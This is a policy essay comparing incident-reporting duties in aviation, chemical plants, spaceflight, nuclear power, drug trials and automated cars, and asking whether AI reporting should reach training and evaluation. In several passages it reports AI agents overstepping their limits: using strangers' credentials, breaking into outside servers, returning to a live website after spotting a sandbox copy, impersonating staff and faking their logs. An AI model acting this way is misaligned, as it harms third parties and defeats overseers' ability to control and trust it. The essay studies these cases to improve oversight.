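Even if Boeing had discovered the missing bolts after delivery, it is doubtful that 21.3 would have required a report. The 13 listed occurrences do not include sudden loss of cabin pressure. The item on structural defects refers to causes within the material, such as fatigue and corrosion, and does not obviously cover missing bolts. Another item covers structural defects that interfere with control of the aircraft, and it might have applied if Boeing had expected a detached plug to damage the tail. A manufacturer would be foolish to keep quiet about such a discovery, but the gap shows that lists, although they make a duty easy to apply, can miss events their drafters did not think of.

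There were more warning signs about the factory than about the individual aircraft. Boeing's procedure for removing parts had a documented history of compliance problems going back at least 10 years. The FAA had accepted Boeing's attempts to correct them, but these did not work. By early 2023, experienced workers had also been reporting that newer colleagues needed more training. In June 2023, three months before workers opened the plug, Boeing began a risk assessment of removals because the problems kept recurring. The assessment was still in progress when the accident happened.

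A duty to report production faults would therefore have added something, but perhaps not much. The FAA already knew about the failures to follow the procedure. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's records and audit planning did not enable it to identify repeated problems, and recommended that it keep audit records for more than five years. As with the valve at Davis-Besse, the regulator had relevant information but did not learn from it in time.

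Some production faults would also escape a reporting duty because nobody records them. A search of Boeing's records found 62 occasions since 2018 on which staff documented opening or removing a plug, but it could not reveal how often workers skipped the paperwork. None of the staff who gave statements said they knew who had opened the plug on the Alaska aircraft. A duty on AI developers to report what happens in training would have the same weakness if they did not log what their agents did.

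Aviation regulators have another source of information about production. The FAA approves each manufacturer's quality system and audits it, as it did at Boeing in June 2023. The audits failed to prevent this accident, but they let the FAA inspect the factory without waiting for a report. None of the three US state AI laws provides for comparable routine inspections of training runs.

### Releases from chemical plants

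The US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents but does not impose fines. Under a rule it adopted in 2020, a plant's owner or operator must report an accidental release of a hazardous substance into the air within eight hours if it causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage. The rule does not distinguish normal operation from start-up, shutdown or repair. Like California's AI law, it excludes events that cause less harm than its threshold.

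Another federal duty partly fills the gap. A company must immediately notify the National Response Center, a government hotline, if it releases more than a set quantity of a listed hazardous substance, even if nobody is hurt. But the main statute behind this duty exempts petroleum, so the duty may not cover a leak of flammable liquid at a refinery.

Companies mostly keep their records of near misses to themselves. Under workplace safety rules dating from 1992, a company that handles large quantities of dangerous chemicals must investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The company must start the investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years. Inspectors can ask to see the report, but the company doesn't have to send it to anyone.

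The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people, shows how this can fail. Workers were restarting a unit after a maintenance shutdown. They pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without draining any, while faulty instruments misled them about the level. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air, erupted from the top of the stack and ignited. Those killed were in or near temporary offices that BP had placed close to the unit.

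The CSB found that the same stack had produced eight earlier serious releases of flammable material. Most previous start-ups of the tower had also involved high liquid levels. BP did not investigate these events. They were precursors in the strict sense, because the later accident followed the same path and differed in how much liquid escaped and whether it caught fire near people.

The duty to investigate near misses already applied during start-up, but nobody outside the refinery would normally learn whether BP had carried out the investigations. Even a short notice of each release could have let a regulator see that the same stack kept discharging and ask why. The CSB could not have required such notices in 2005 because it had no reporting rule until 2020, although Congress had told it in 1990 to create one.

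The CSB's report on Texas City cites a 1990s estimate by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, that process safety incidents are five times as frequent during start-up as in normal operation. The estimate is rough, but a higher rate is plausible because workers do by hand what automatic controls normally do, and conditions change quickly. A rule that excluded start-up would therefore miss far more incidents than the phase's short duration suggests. The same could be true of AI evaluations, in which developers remove safeguards and give models unfamiliar tasks, although nobody has measured a comparable incident rate for them.

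### Rockets before launch

The FAA also regulates commercial spaceflight by licensing launches and re-entries. Its rules define a mishap as an event that is associated with a licensed or permitted activity and results in a death, a serious injury, the unplanned loss of the vehicle or another listed outcome. The company must notify the FAA immediately if someone has died or been seriously injured, and within 24 hours of other mishaps. It must also submit a preliminary written report within five days.

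The licence sets the phase limit. A licensed launch begins before the rocket leaves the ground, usually with hazardous preparations at the launch site such as loading propellant. Building the rocket and testing its engines elsewhere normally come earlier and need no launch licence.

On 1 September 2016 a Falcon 9 rocket exploded on its pad at Cape Canaveral, Florida, while its manufacturer, SpaceX, was loading propellant for an engine test two days before the planned launch. Nobody was hurt, but the explosion destroyed the rocket and its satellite. SpaceX led the investigation and the FAA oversaw it. The investigators traced the explosion to a tank of compressed helium wrapped in carbon fibre. The FAA accepted the findings before SpaceX resumed launches in January 2017.

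The upper stage of a Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, exploded on 18 June 2025, again while the company was loading propellant for an engine test. Nobody was hurt. This time the vehicle was on a test stand at a separate site in Texas, some miles from the launch pad. SpaceX had to report the loss as a mishap if the FAA regarded the test as part of preparing a licensed launch, but the mishap rule did not apply if the FAA regarded it as development work.

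The rules can be read either way, since the FAA and a company can agree that a launch begins somewhere other than the launch site. But a stage that had not yet passed its engine test, at a site built for testing, looks more like a product in development than a rocket awaiting launch, though the physical danger was much the same as in 2016.

Other reporting duties would cover only part of what the licence leaves out. Employers must report a worker's death to the federal workplace safety agency within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24. The June 2025 explosion caused neither. It was too large to hide, so the FAA would have known about it without a report. A reporting duty adds more when outsiders cannot see the event or when the regulator needs to know the cause.

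The cause could well have mattered to the FAA. SpaceX's early analysis pointed to another pressure vessel, this time containing nitrogen. The two vessels had different contents and positions, so the failures may have had little else in common. But a regulator deciding whether to license the next flight would want to know whether they did, and a component fault is just as relevant when it appears on a test stand. SpaceX needed the FAA's approval for later launches, so it had a practical reason to share its findings. AI developers in the US generally need no such approval before releasing a model.

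### A proposal for AI based on aviation

Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, proposes a reporting duty for AI modeled on those in aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous biological agents. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. A government agency could investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

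The proposal avoids the high harm thresholds of the state laws. If a developer had claimed that its model could not help an attacker break into a power company, it would have to report a single successful demonstration, even if no company lost power. But each developer would partly define its own duty, because a vague or modest claim is harder to weaken than a precise one. The agency would need to check the cases before relying on them.

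Ortega limits the regime to publicly deployed systems, but notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use. Aviation's accident rule is broader and covers test flights of unsold aircraft. The Hugging Face breach might have been reportable under the proposal, but only because a released model was involved. The research model would not have had a national security case that the breach could weaken.

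## Sectors whose duties reach testing, shutdown and repair

Operators of US nuclear plants must report safety problems even while a reactor is shut down for repairs. Drug companies must report suspected harm in trials, years before they are allowed to sell the drug. Makers of automated cars must report crashes of test vehicles, and California has also required them to count how often a test driver had to take over. All three duties work in practice, but the reports vary a good deal in usefulness.

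### Nuclear reports in every operating state

Section 50.73 of the US nuclear regulations requires nuclear plant operators to report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 60 days of discovering them. The duty applies "regardless of the plant mode or power level" (eCFR, *Licensee event report system*), so it covers refuelling, repairs and start-up as well as normal running. Part 53, a newer set of rules for reactors of any design, uses the same wording (eCFR).

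Many of the listed events involve no damage. An operator must report anything that "could have prevented" a safety system from shutting down the reactor, removing heat or containing radioactive material. This includes a design mistake discovered before it has had any effect. The failure of a single component is exempt from this clause if a backup in the same system was available. The operator must also report most starts of emergency equipment, such as the pumps that cool the core.

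A nuclear operator need not report that emergency equipment started if a planned test called for it, but this exception doesn't cover a start outside the planned sequence, even during a test. California's AI law exempts deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and commentators disagree about how much of a test that covers. The nuclear wording is easier to apply because an inspector can compare the event with the test plan. An AI law could similarly exempt whatever the plan provided for and require a report if an agent took any other action on a specified list, such as contacting an outside server.

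The duty also covers events from the previous three years, so an operator that finds one in its records still has to report it. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, which would be well within such a limit.

The written report must explain the cause of each failure, if known, how staff discovered the failure, and which other equipment could have done the same job. It must also mention similar earlier events at the plant. If the reactor was shut down at the time, the operator must assess the equipment available to keep it safe. Analysts need these details to calculate how close an event came to core damage, and they could not do so with the short reports that the US state AI laws require. The NRC intended this use from the start, and its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* quotes the agency's 1983 explanation that the information would "aid in identifying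 accident precursors".

Section 50.73 applies only to companies with a licence to operate a plant. Two other duties cover builders and suppliers.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.55(e), construction | The company building the plant | Defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, and serious breakdowns in quality assurance that could have produced one | 2 days after a responsible officer learns of it; written report within 30 days |
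| 10 CFR 50.73, from the start of operation | The plant's operator | Listed events and conditions, in any operating state | 60 days after discovery; a separate rule, 50.72, requires a call within one, four or eight hours for urgent events |
| 10 CFR Part 21, defective parts and services | Suppliers, builders and operators | Defects that could create a substantial safety hazard | The same as for construction |

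Unlike aviation's duties, the construction rule requires a builder to report a serious breakdown in quality assurance even if nobody has found a faulty part. A similar rule might have applied to Boeing's repeated failure to follow its parts-removal procedure, months before anyone took the bolts out of the Alaska Airlines door plug.

Part 21 also covers suppliers, who may know about a defect before the plant does. A supplier that cannot judge how dangerous a defect is must tell its customers within five working days so that they can assess it. None of the AI laws puts a comparable duty on companies that provide test environments. Operators sometimes reveal a defective part in an ordinary event report, and NRC's *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance* lists these reports for others to see. The NRC warns that it has not verified the reports and does not require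 other plants to act on them.

### Vogtle and Paks

A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling because its fuel keeps producing heat. During the shutdown, staff may have opened the cooling system and taken safety equipment apart for maintenance.

On 20 March 1990, Unit 1 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was near the end of a refuelling shutdown. Staff had lowered the water level in the reactor's cooling system. One of the unit's two emergency diesel generators was out of service for maintenance, and so was one of the two transformers that brought in power from the grid. A truck in the electrical yard then backed into a support for the remaining power line. The other generator started twice but stopped each time. For 36 minutes the unit had no power for the pumps that cooled the fuel, and the water warmed from about 32°C to 58°C. Staff got the generator running in an emergency mode that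 bypasses most of its automatic stops. The fuel was not damaged.

The plant's operating rules allowed this much equipment to be out of service during a shutdown, but only briefly at full power. The unit was therefore vulnerable to an accident that would have been a minor problem at another time. A reporting duty limited to reactors producing power would not have covered what happened at Unit 1. The NRC investigated and went on to study shutdown risks across the country, and in 1991 the industry adopted guidelines for planning maintenance shutdowns.

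The NRC later proposed to fine Vogtle's operator for giving it inaccurate information in written reports about how reliably the generator had started in tests after the event. Requiring detailed reports gives a regulator more information, but the regulator still has to check it.

In April 2003, fuel at the Paks plant in Hungary was damaged outside the reactor while Unit 2 was shut down for refuelling. A contractor was cleaning deposits off 30 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) in a tank at the bottom of a deep pool. The cleaning finished on the afternoon of 10 April, but the crane was busy, so the fuel stayed in the closed tank with a small pump to cool it. The pump did not move enough water past the fuel, so steam built up and the fuel overheated. When staff unlocked the lid early the next morning, cold water rushed in and broke up most of the assemblies. Some radioactive gas escaped,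 but nobody suffered serious exposure.

Hungary's nuclear authority first rated the event level 2 on the seven-level international scale, then raised it to level 3 after a camera inspection showed how bad the damage was. Hungary has its own reporting rules, but the American wording would probably have covered the event too, because the plant failed to remove heat from its fuel and released radioactivity.

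The contractor had cleaned earlier batches without damaging them, and the tank was temporary equipment that had received less scrutiny than the reactor. Anthropic's July incidents also began in an outside company's environment, where each side misunderstood what the other had set up. A reporting duty that covers only the main product in normal use would probably miss such accidents.

The NRC has trimmed the nuclear duty because of the burden it imposed. Callan (1998), in *Rulemaking to Modify Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*, set out a plan to reduce the burden of reporting events with little or no safety significance. In 2000 the NRC amended the rule to drop unimportant events and extend the deadline from 30 to 60 days, but it kept the clause on plant mode and did not exempt any phase.

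### Reports from drug trials

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the US must first file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The company is then the sponsor of the trial, and the doctors who run it are the investigators. Under section 312.32 of the drug regulations, the sponsor must report potential serious risks to the FDA and to every investigator testing the drug. The investigators can act on the warning at once, for example by watching patients more closely or stopping treatment.

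eCFR's *IND safety reporting* gives two deadlines. The usual one is 15 calendar days after the sponsor determines that the information qualifies. For an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has 7 days from when it first receives the information. A company could put off the 15-day report by taking a long time to decide, but it cannot delay the 7-day report in this way.

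An event in a trial normally requires one of these expedited reports only if it meets three criteria:

- It is serious, which means death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity, a birth defect or an event of similar medical importance.
- It is unexpected, because the investigator brochure (the sponsor's document on the drug's known risks) does not list it or lists only a milder or less specific form.
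- It is suspected, because there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it.

Limiting reports to unexpected side effects keeps the FDA from receiving the same information repeatedly. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, a case of liver failure is unexpected and must be reported. A side effect known from similar drugs also counts as unexpected until the brochure lists it for the drug being tested. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting it by citing a general warning about that class of drugs.

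The word "suspected" is necessary because people in trials are often already ill, and a death in a cancer trial may well be due to the cancer. A single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and dangerous skin reaction, is enough for a report because drugs are known to cause it. For a common event, such as a heart attack in older patients, the sponsor has to compare how often it happens with and without the drug.

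The sponsor must also report any clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction, and any animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even if someone else did the research. These provisions can produce a warning before any participant is harmed. The AI equivalent might be a simulated test in which a model attacks a network it mistakes for a real one.

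Once the FDA approves the drug, the duty changes to cover any adverse event associated with the drug's use, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*).

| | In trials, before approval (21 CFR 312.32) | After approval (21 CFR 314.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Events that need an urgent report | Serious, unexpected and suspected | Serious and unexpected; for cases that doctors or patients volunteer, the company need not suspect the drug |
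| Deadline | 15 days after the sponsor decides that the event qualifies; 7 days after first receipt if it is fatal or life-threatening | 15 days after first receipt |
| Rise in the rate of a known serious reaction | Urgent report | No urgent report since 1997 |
| Milder or expected events | Annual report | Periodic reports |

In a drug trial, the sponsor has records for every participant and can look for a cause. After approval, it depends on what doctors and patients choose to report, often without the details it would need. The rule for approved drugs therefore requires it to report more cases and use less judgement. Older FDA guidance on periodic reports covers even expected, non-serious reactions in the US. In 1997, FDA stopped requiring urgent reports when reactions to approved drugs became more frequent, but its 2010 rule for trials does require such reports.

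Among fatal cases, those in trials, before the product is on sale, have the shortest reporting deadline. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, by contrast, mostly begins when a system is placed on the market. Companies sometimes miss the 15-day deadline for reporting to the FDA after a product is approved. Pinar Karaca-Mandic and her colleagues examined 1,613,079 reports from 2004 to 2014 that were subject to this deadline, and 9.94% were late, according to MDedge, a medical news site. Patients had died in about a quarter of the late cases.

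### How informative the trial reports were

From 2006 to 2014, the FDA's cancer and blood disease office received an average of 17,686 expedited safety reports from drug trials a year, about 48 a day. The FDA rewrote the reporting rule in 2010 to reduce the number of useless reports, but Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues (2016) found in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* that the number per investigational new drug application rose slightly afterwards.

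They also audited 160 reports, chosen at random from those the office received in 2015. Only 22 (14%) were informative. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) explains that 38 reports met all three criteria, but 16 of those described events to be expected in patients with that disease. More than half of the reports (54%) concerned reactions that the brochure or label already listed. *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (Oncology Practice Management, 2017) gives the 54% as a share of the uninformative reports only, and adds that in half the cases the sponsor had not stated whether the drug was the likely cause.

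Given the sample size, the true share of informative reports could be about five percentage points higher or lower. The result comes from one office, whose trials involve very sick people, so the share may be higher for drugs that healthier people take. Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer who co-wrote the study, told a 2017 conference that the volume of reports made real safety signals much harder to detect. That is plausible, but the audit did not count signals the FDA missed.

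The result is often relevant to arguments against broad reporting duties, but it supports the narrower point that companies sent most of these reports without being legally required to. Of the 160 reports, 122 failed at least one of the criteria. Jarow and his colleagues blamed fear of liability, differences between countries' rules, and unclear thresholds for comparing groups of patients. A company risks far more trouble by omitting a required report than by sending a superfluous one. Jarow complains in Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often.

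A new AI duty could easily have the same problem. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is at least as vague as "suspected", so a cautious developer might report every odd action by an agent. AI developers seem to have read the definitions narrowly so far, but larger fines could change that.

The FDA kept asking for trial reports but helped companies apply the criteria. Its staff contacted individual sponsors with examples of uninformative reports. Chuk said that companies that had invested in following the 2010 rule submitted drastically fewer such reports. *Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports* (Bonomi, Stuccio and colleagues, 2020), a paper co-written by FDA staff, lists serious events that doctors should anticipate in lung cancer patients whatever drug they take. A sponsor can use such a list to decide which events to analyse as a group instead of reporting one by one.

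The FDA issued draft guidance on group analysis in 2015, replaced it with a wider draft in 2021, and issued the final version in December 2025, more than 15 years after the rule. *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025) revises the recommended methods so that sponsors less often have to find out which patients received the drug, since knowing this can bias a trial. The guidance is not binding.

### Automated vehicles on public roads

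Automated cars are AI systems that companies test on public roads, and federal and state authorities already require reports about them. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers both self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises.

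The order covers test cars with safety drivers as well as robotaxis carrying customers. It is limited to public roads, so it does not cover a crash on a closed track. For an AI agent, the equivalent of driving on a public road would be contact with computers that its developer does not control. Most of the 2026 incidents involved such contact, whether or not the model was on the market.

NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025, but it still covers test vehicles. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, instead of one. For driver-assistance systems, they no longer have to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. For self-driving cars, they must report a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

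In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The federal order did not yet exist, and Arizona did not require companies to report on their tests. Federal investigators later learned that Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes in the previous 18 months. Another vehicle had hit Uber's car in 33 of them, so a count of crashes would have been a poor warning. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. This mattered more than the number of crashes, and a regulator could have learned it only from a report that described how the car behaved.

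Descriptions in incident reports can also be incomplete. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### California's disengagement reports

California required reports not only of crashes but also of events close to near misses. Companies with a permit to test automated cars had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles a yearly list of disengagements, along with the miles each car had driven. A disengagement occurs when the automated mode fails or the driver has to take over for safety. Companies with a permit to deploy their cars commercially did not have to report disengagements on commercial journeys. The duty therefore covered testing but not deployment, the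 reverse of the usual limit in AI law, and a company could stop reporting a car's disengagements once the car began to carry paying passengers on the same streets.

Journalists used the figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement. In the 2018 reports, Waymo drove about 11,000 miles per disengagement and Apple about one. This ratio was not a reliable measure of relative safety, because the companies counted disengagements differently. Apple counted very liberally for part of the year, while Waymo used simulation to decide whether a takeover had been necessary for safety.

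Suppose two companies run identical software, and the drivers at both take over once every 100 miles. One company reports every takeover. The other replays each takeover in a simulator, finds that the car would have coped in 49 cases out of 50, and reports only the remaining one. It can then claim 5,000 miles per disengagement, while the first company reports 100.

Even if two companies counted disengagements the same way, comparing them would be unfair if one tested on quiet suburban roads and the other in the centre of San Francisco. A company that looks for difficult situations will have more disengagements and may learn more from them. Ranking companies by disengagements also gave them a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous. Waymo and Cruise both publicly criticised the measure in 2020.

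The federal crash reports do not include the total miles that each company's cars have driven, so a large fleet looks worse than a small one. Cars that automatically send crash data to their maker also generate more reports than cars that don't. Similarly, AI developers that search their logs thoroughly will report more incidents and look worse than those that don't.

In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement report, and it revised the draft that December. Companies would instead report system failures that affect driving and occasions when a car gets stuck in traffic. They would have to supply data on deployed cars as well as test cars, which would remove the current limit to testing. The new categories are also harder to manipulate because other drivers can see a stranded car, although companies would still have some discretion over what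 they called a system failure.

### How well these duties would fit AI

Each of these duties relies on some conditions that frontier AI lacks.

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Drug trials | Automated cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official permission | Operating licence | IND, which the FDA can put on hold | Permit in California; the federal order needs none | Generally none in the US before release |
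| Stable design | Changes slowly and under formal control | Normally the same compound throughout a trial | Frequent software updates | Frequent changes to weights, tools and safeguards |
| Known accident sequence | Detailed models of core damage | Often unknown for a new drug | Familiar kinds of crash, with less familiar software faults | No accepted sequence for a catastrophe |
| Measure of exposure | Years of reactor operation | Patients and doses | Miles, though some are harder than others | None agreed |

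A regulator can enforce a duty more easily if it can threaten to take away a company's licence. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the 2023 crash. But NHTSA's order applies to companies that need no federal licence to test, and relies on the agency's existing powers to investigate vehicle defects. A legislature could likewise require AI developers to report incidents during training without making them apply for permission to train.

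The NRC's probability scores would be the hardest part to copy because they depend on a stable design and a known accident sequence. Simpler parts would transfer: a duty that applies in every operating state, a written test plan that limits the exception for tests, a detailed account of which safeguards were still working, and a duty on suppliers, since outside companies run many of the tests. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, so reporting covers even reactors that will never sell electricity.

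Drug trials may be the better model for unreleased AI, because their reporting rule does not require anyone to know in advance how an accident could happen. The sponsor writes down what it expects and reports serious departures. A developer could keep a similar document from the moment it gives a model tools, listing what the model is known to do and how often. If the list included sometimes retrying a blocked connection, another retry would not need a report, but stealing a password would. Ortega's proposal works similarly for released models.

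A developer might try to avoid reporting by listing every imaginable misdeed as expected. The drug rule addresses this because a general warning is not specific enough to make a reaction expected, and a clinically important increase in a listed reaction must still be reported. A developer could look for the cause of an incident by rerunning the agent, but the model may have changed by the time anyone investigates. NHTSA's crash form has a field for the software version, and an AI report would need at least the version and the tools and safeguards in use.

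The lack of an exposure measure would cause the most trouble if a regulator published incident rates, because a run in a sealed environment generally carries less risk than an hour with open internet access. Until developers agree on what to count, a regulator would do better to ask each one for the number of runs with tools and outside access, and compare those figures only with the same developer's earlier ones.

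## Does partial coverage hide precursors, and would wider duties help?

Nuclear operators must report trouble during repairs, and drug companies must report it during trials, so a duty that reaches every phase can work at least in those industries. The argument for giving AI developers a similar duty has five premises:

1. Serious failures have precursors.
2. Many precursors arise in phases that current duties omit.
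3. Without a duty, outsiders do not reliably learn of them.
4. Reports would change what developers and authorities do.
5. The gain would exceed the cost.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an independent 85% chance should give the whole argument only about 44%. The evidence that precursors exist and go unreported is fairly good, but the evidence that reports would change anything without imposing too great a burden is weaker.

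### Do serious failures have precursors?

Aviation has an example as clear as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew flying into Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their approach clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines.

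The Hugging Face breach also had precursors. OpenAI's agents used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May and had taken over an internal software service by 5 July, days before the break-in.

Such cases can mislead, because anyone who works backwards from an accident will find something that looks like a warning. To judge how well warnings predict accidents, one must also count the similar events that no accident followed. Most such events are harmless. The NRC documented 138 precursors in a decade in which no reactor core was damaged. Nobody can make that comparison for AI catastrophes, since none has happened. A very capable model might also behave well until it could do serious damage, and so give no warning.

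But a precursor can be useful even if it predicts nothing. If an agent escapes through a gap in a test environment, developers should close the gap whether or not a disaster would have followed. And a model that could hide its behaviour perfectly would probably have had predecessors that tried and got caught, like the agents that faked their logs. This is an assumption, and it could be wrong if ability jumps sharply from one model to the next. The premise is well supported for break-ins like those of 2026, but it hasn't been tested for anything much worse.

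### Do they arise in the omitted phases?

Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation, according to a TechRadar article. The Mitiga executive who wrote it thinks the true number is probably over 80 and that about half the incidents reached an outside party.

Developers found many of these cases by searching their test records, which helps explain why the cases come from tests. Much less is public about what released agents do on customers' systems, where the customer holds the records. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the more worrying event of the summer was a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, which involved no unreleased model. The researchers showed that freely available models could power a worm, a program that copies itself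 from one machine to the next, and the worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang add that half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 could operate in unconstrained environments.

Many precursors arise before release, but nobody knows whether most do. Limiting duties to certain phases is only part of the problem. California's law already applies to unreleased models, but most of the events of 2026 fell outside it because they did too little harm.

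### An invented example of how the limits combine

Suppose, using invented figures, that developers have 200 control failures in a year, 150 before release and 50 after, and that 10% of each group cause harm. If a duty covers only harmful events in released systems, developers must report 50 × 0.1 = 5 failures.

Removing only the phase limit would raise the number of reports to 20, and removing only the harm threshold would raise it to 50. Removing both would bring in all 200. The combined change adds 195 reports, compared with 15 and 45 for the separate changes, because 135 of the failures are harmless and occur before release, so they would go unreported if either limit remained.

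Developers can report only what they notice. If they notice 90% of harmful failures but only 30% of harmless ones, the widest duty would produce 72 reports instead of 200. If better monitoring raised the share of harmless failures noticed to 60%, the total would rise to 126. Under the narrowest duty, the same monitoring would add no reports, because all the extra failures it revealed would be harmless.

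Harm may also depend on the phase. Released systems can hurt more users, so perhaps 14 of the 20 harmful failures happen after release. Alternatively, perhaps 18 of the 20 happen before release, because developers switch safeguards off for some tests.

| Duty | Developers notice everything | They notice 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless failures | 14 of 20 harmful failures follow release | 18 of 20 harmful failures precede release |
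|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released systems, harm only | 5 | 4.5 | 14 | 2 |
| All phases, harm only | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Released systems, no harm threshold | 50 | 18 | 50 | 50 |
| All phases, no harm threshold | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 |

The last two columns assume that developers notice everything. This changes only the top row, because the other duties depend on the total number of harmful failures or of failures after release. If most harm follows release, a legislature that ignores the earlier phases misses little of the harm but most of the precursors.

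### Would outsiders learn of them anyway?

Fischer and Presta write that companies now decide how, when and what to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that the public heard of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and developers' own announcements. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

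Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. Companies typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the Medicare breach, and Anthropic notified the police in Philadelphia after 81 days. A victim that kept its logs for 90 days would have had six days left to save them in the first case and nine in the second.

Voluntary disclosure sometimes works. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research institute, where they tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one twice. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, says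 both organisations published accounts voluntarily. He thinks each was candid because it could be certain that the other would publish.

That pressure exists only if the victim knows what happened. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed a break-in, so Anthropic could have kept quiet at little risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that developers who volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative companies do, so disclosure may even leave them worse off.

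Developers also share information privately. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of its sharing agreement led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, though it gives no examples. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how members use the agreement were unclear. Even if the agreement works well, it informs the six members but not the owners of servers an agent might enter.

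A legal duty would not fully solve the problem, as the EU's experience shows. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before the public knew, but the Commission learned of other cases from the press.

### Would reports change practice?

The best evidence that wider duties would help is Anthropic's response to OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Within two days, Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations and begun the search that uncovered three break-ins. But OpenAI's announcement was public, and a confidential report to California's emergency office would not have prompted that search unless the office had warned other developers.

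Davis-Besse is a counterexample, because the regulator had the report but the lesson did not reach the operators who needed it. GovAI sees a similar weakness in the EU's rules, which require neither an independent investigation of an incident nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement its law, Ziosi (2026) counts the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape the state's handling of AI risk for years.

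One answer is to send reports to more people. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that government, other developers and independent experts all receive information on incidents, near misses and test results before release. Only government would see the details of training runs. A developer would receive information only if it also contributed some. This rule gives companies a reason to join, but it works poorly for urgent warnings, because a small laboratory that has contributed nothing may be using the same faulty test environment as other developers and would not receive the warning.

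Another answer is a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Arnold and Llerena want one modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, with the power to compel documents and testimony. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that, as far as the two know, outsiders have examined the Hugging Face breach only with OpenAI's consent.

Reports are therefore likely to change practice if someone competent analyses them and shares the lessons. Widening the duty to report without providing for that would mostly increase the number of reports on file.

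### The case for narrow duties

Nobody has measured the benefits or drawbacks of AI incident reporting. The paperwork is probably light, because there are few frontier developers and the state laws require only short reports. People who favour narrow duties are more concerned about indirect drawbacks.

Opponents of wider duties argue that they could discourage useful research. A safety test often succeeds by making a model misbehave, and if researchers must report each misbehaviour to a regulator, they may avoid the experiments they would learn most from. The EU wrote its exclusion for research with this concern in mind, and a recital to the AI Act states that the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. The argument is persuasive for sealed tests but much weaker once an agent is running code on another company's servers. Even for sealed tests, a legislature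 could require reports but exempt events that the written test plan provided for, as the nuclear rules do.

The Frontier Model Forum would leave precursors to voluntary channels, mainly because it worries that requiring companies to report them would produce noise. It also argues that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, making the results impossible to compare. Under the Forum's own agreement, recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, which makes it easier to speak freely. The Forum fears that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a duty to report to the state.

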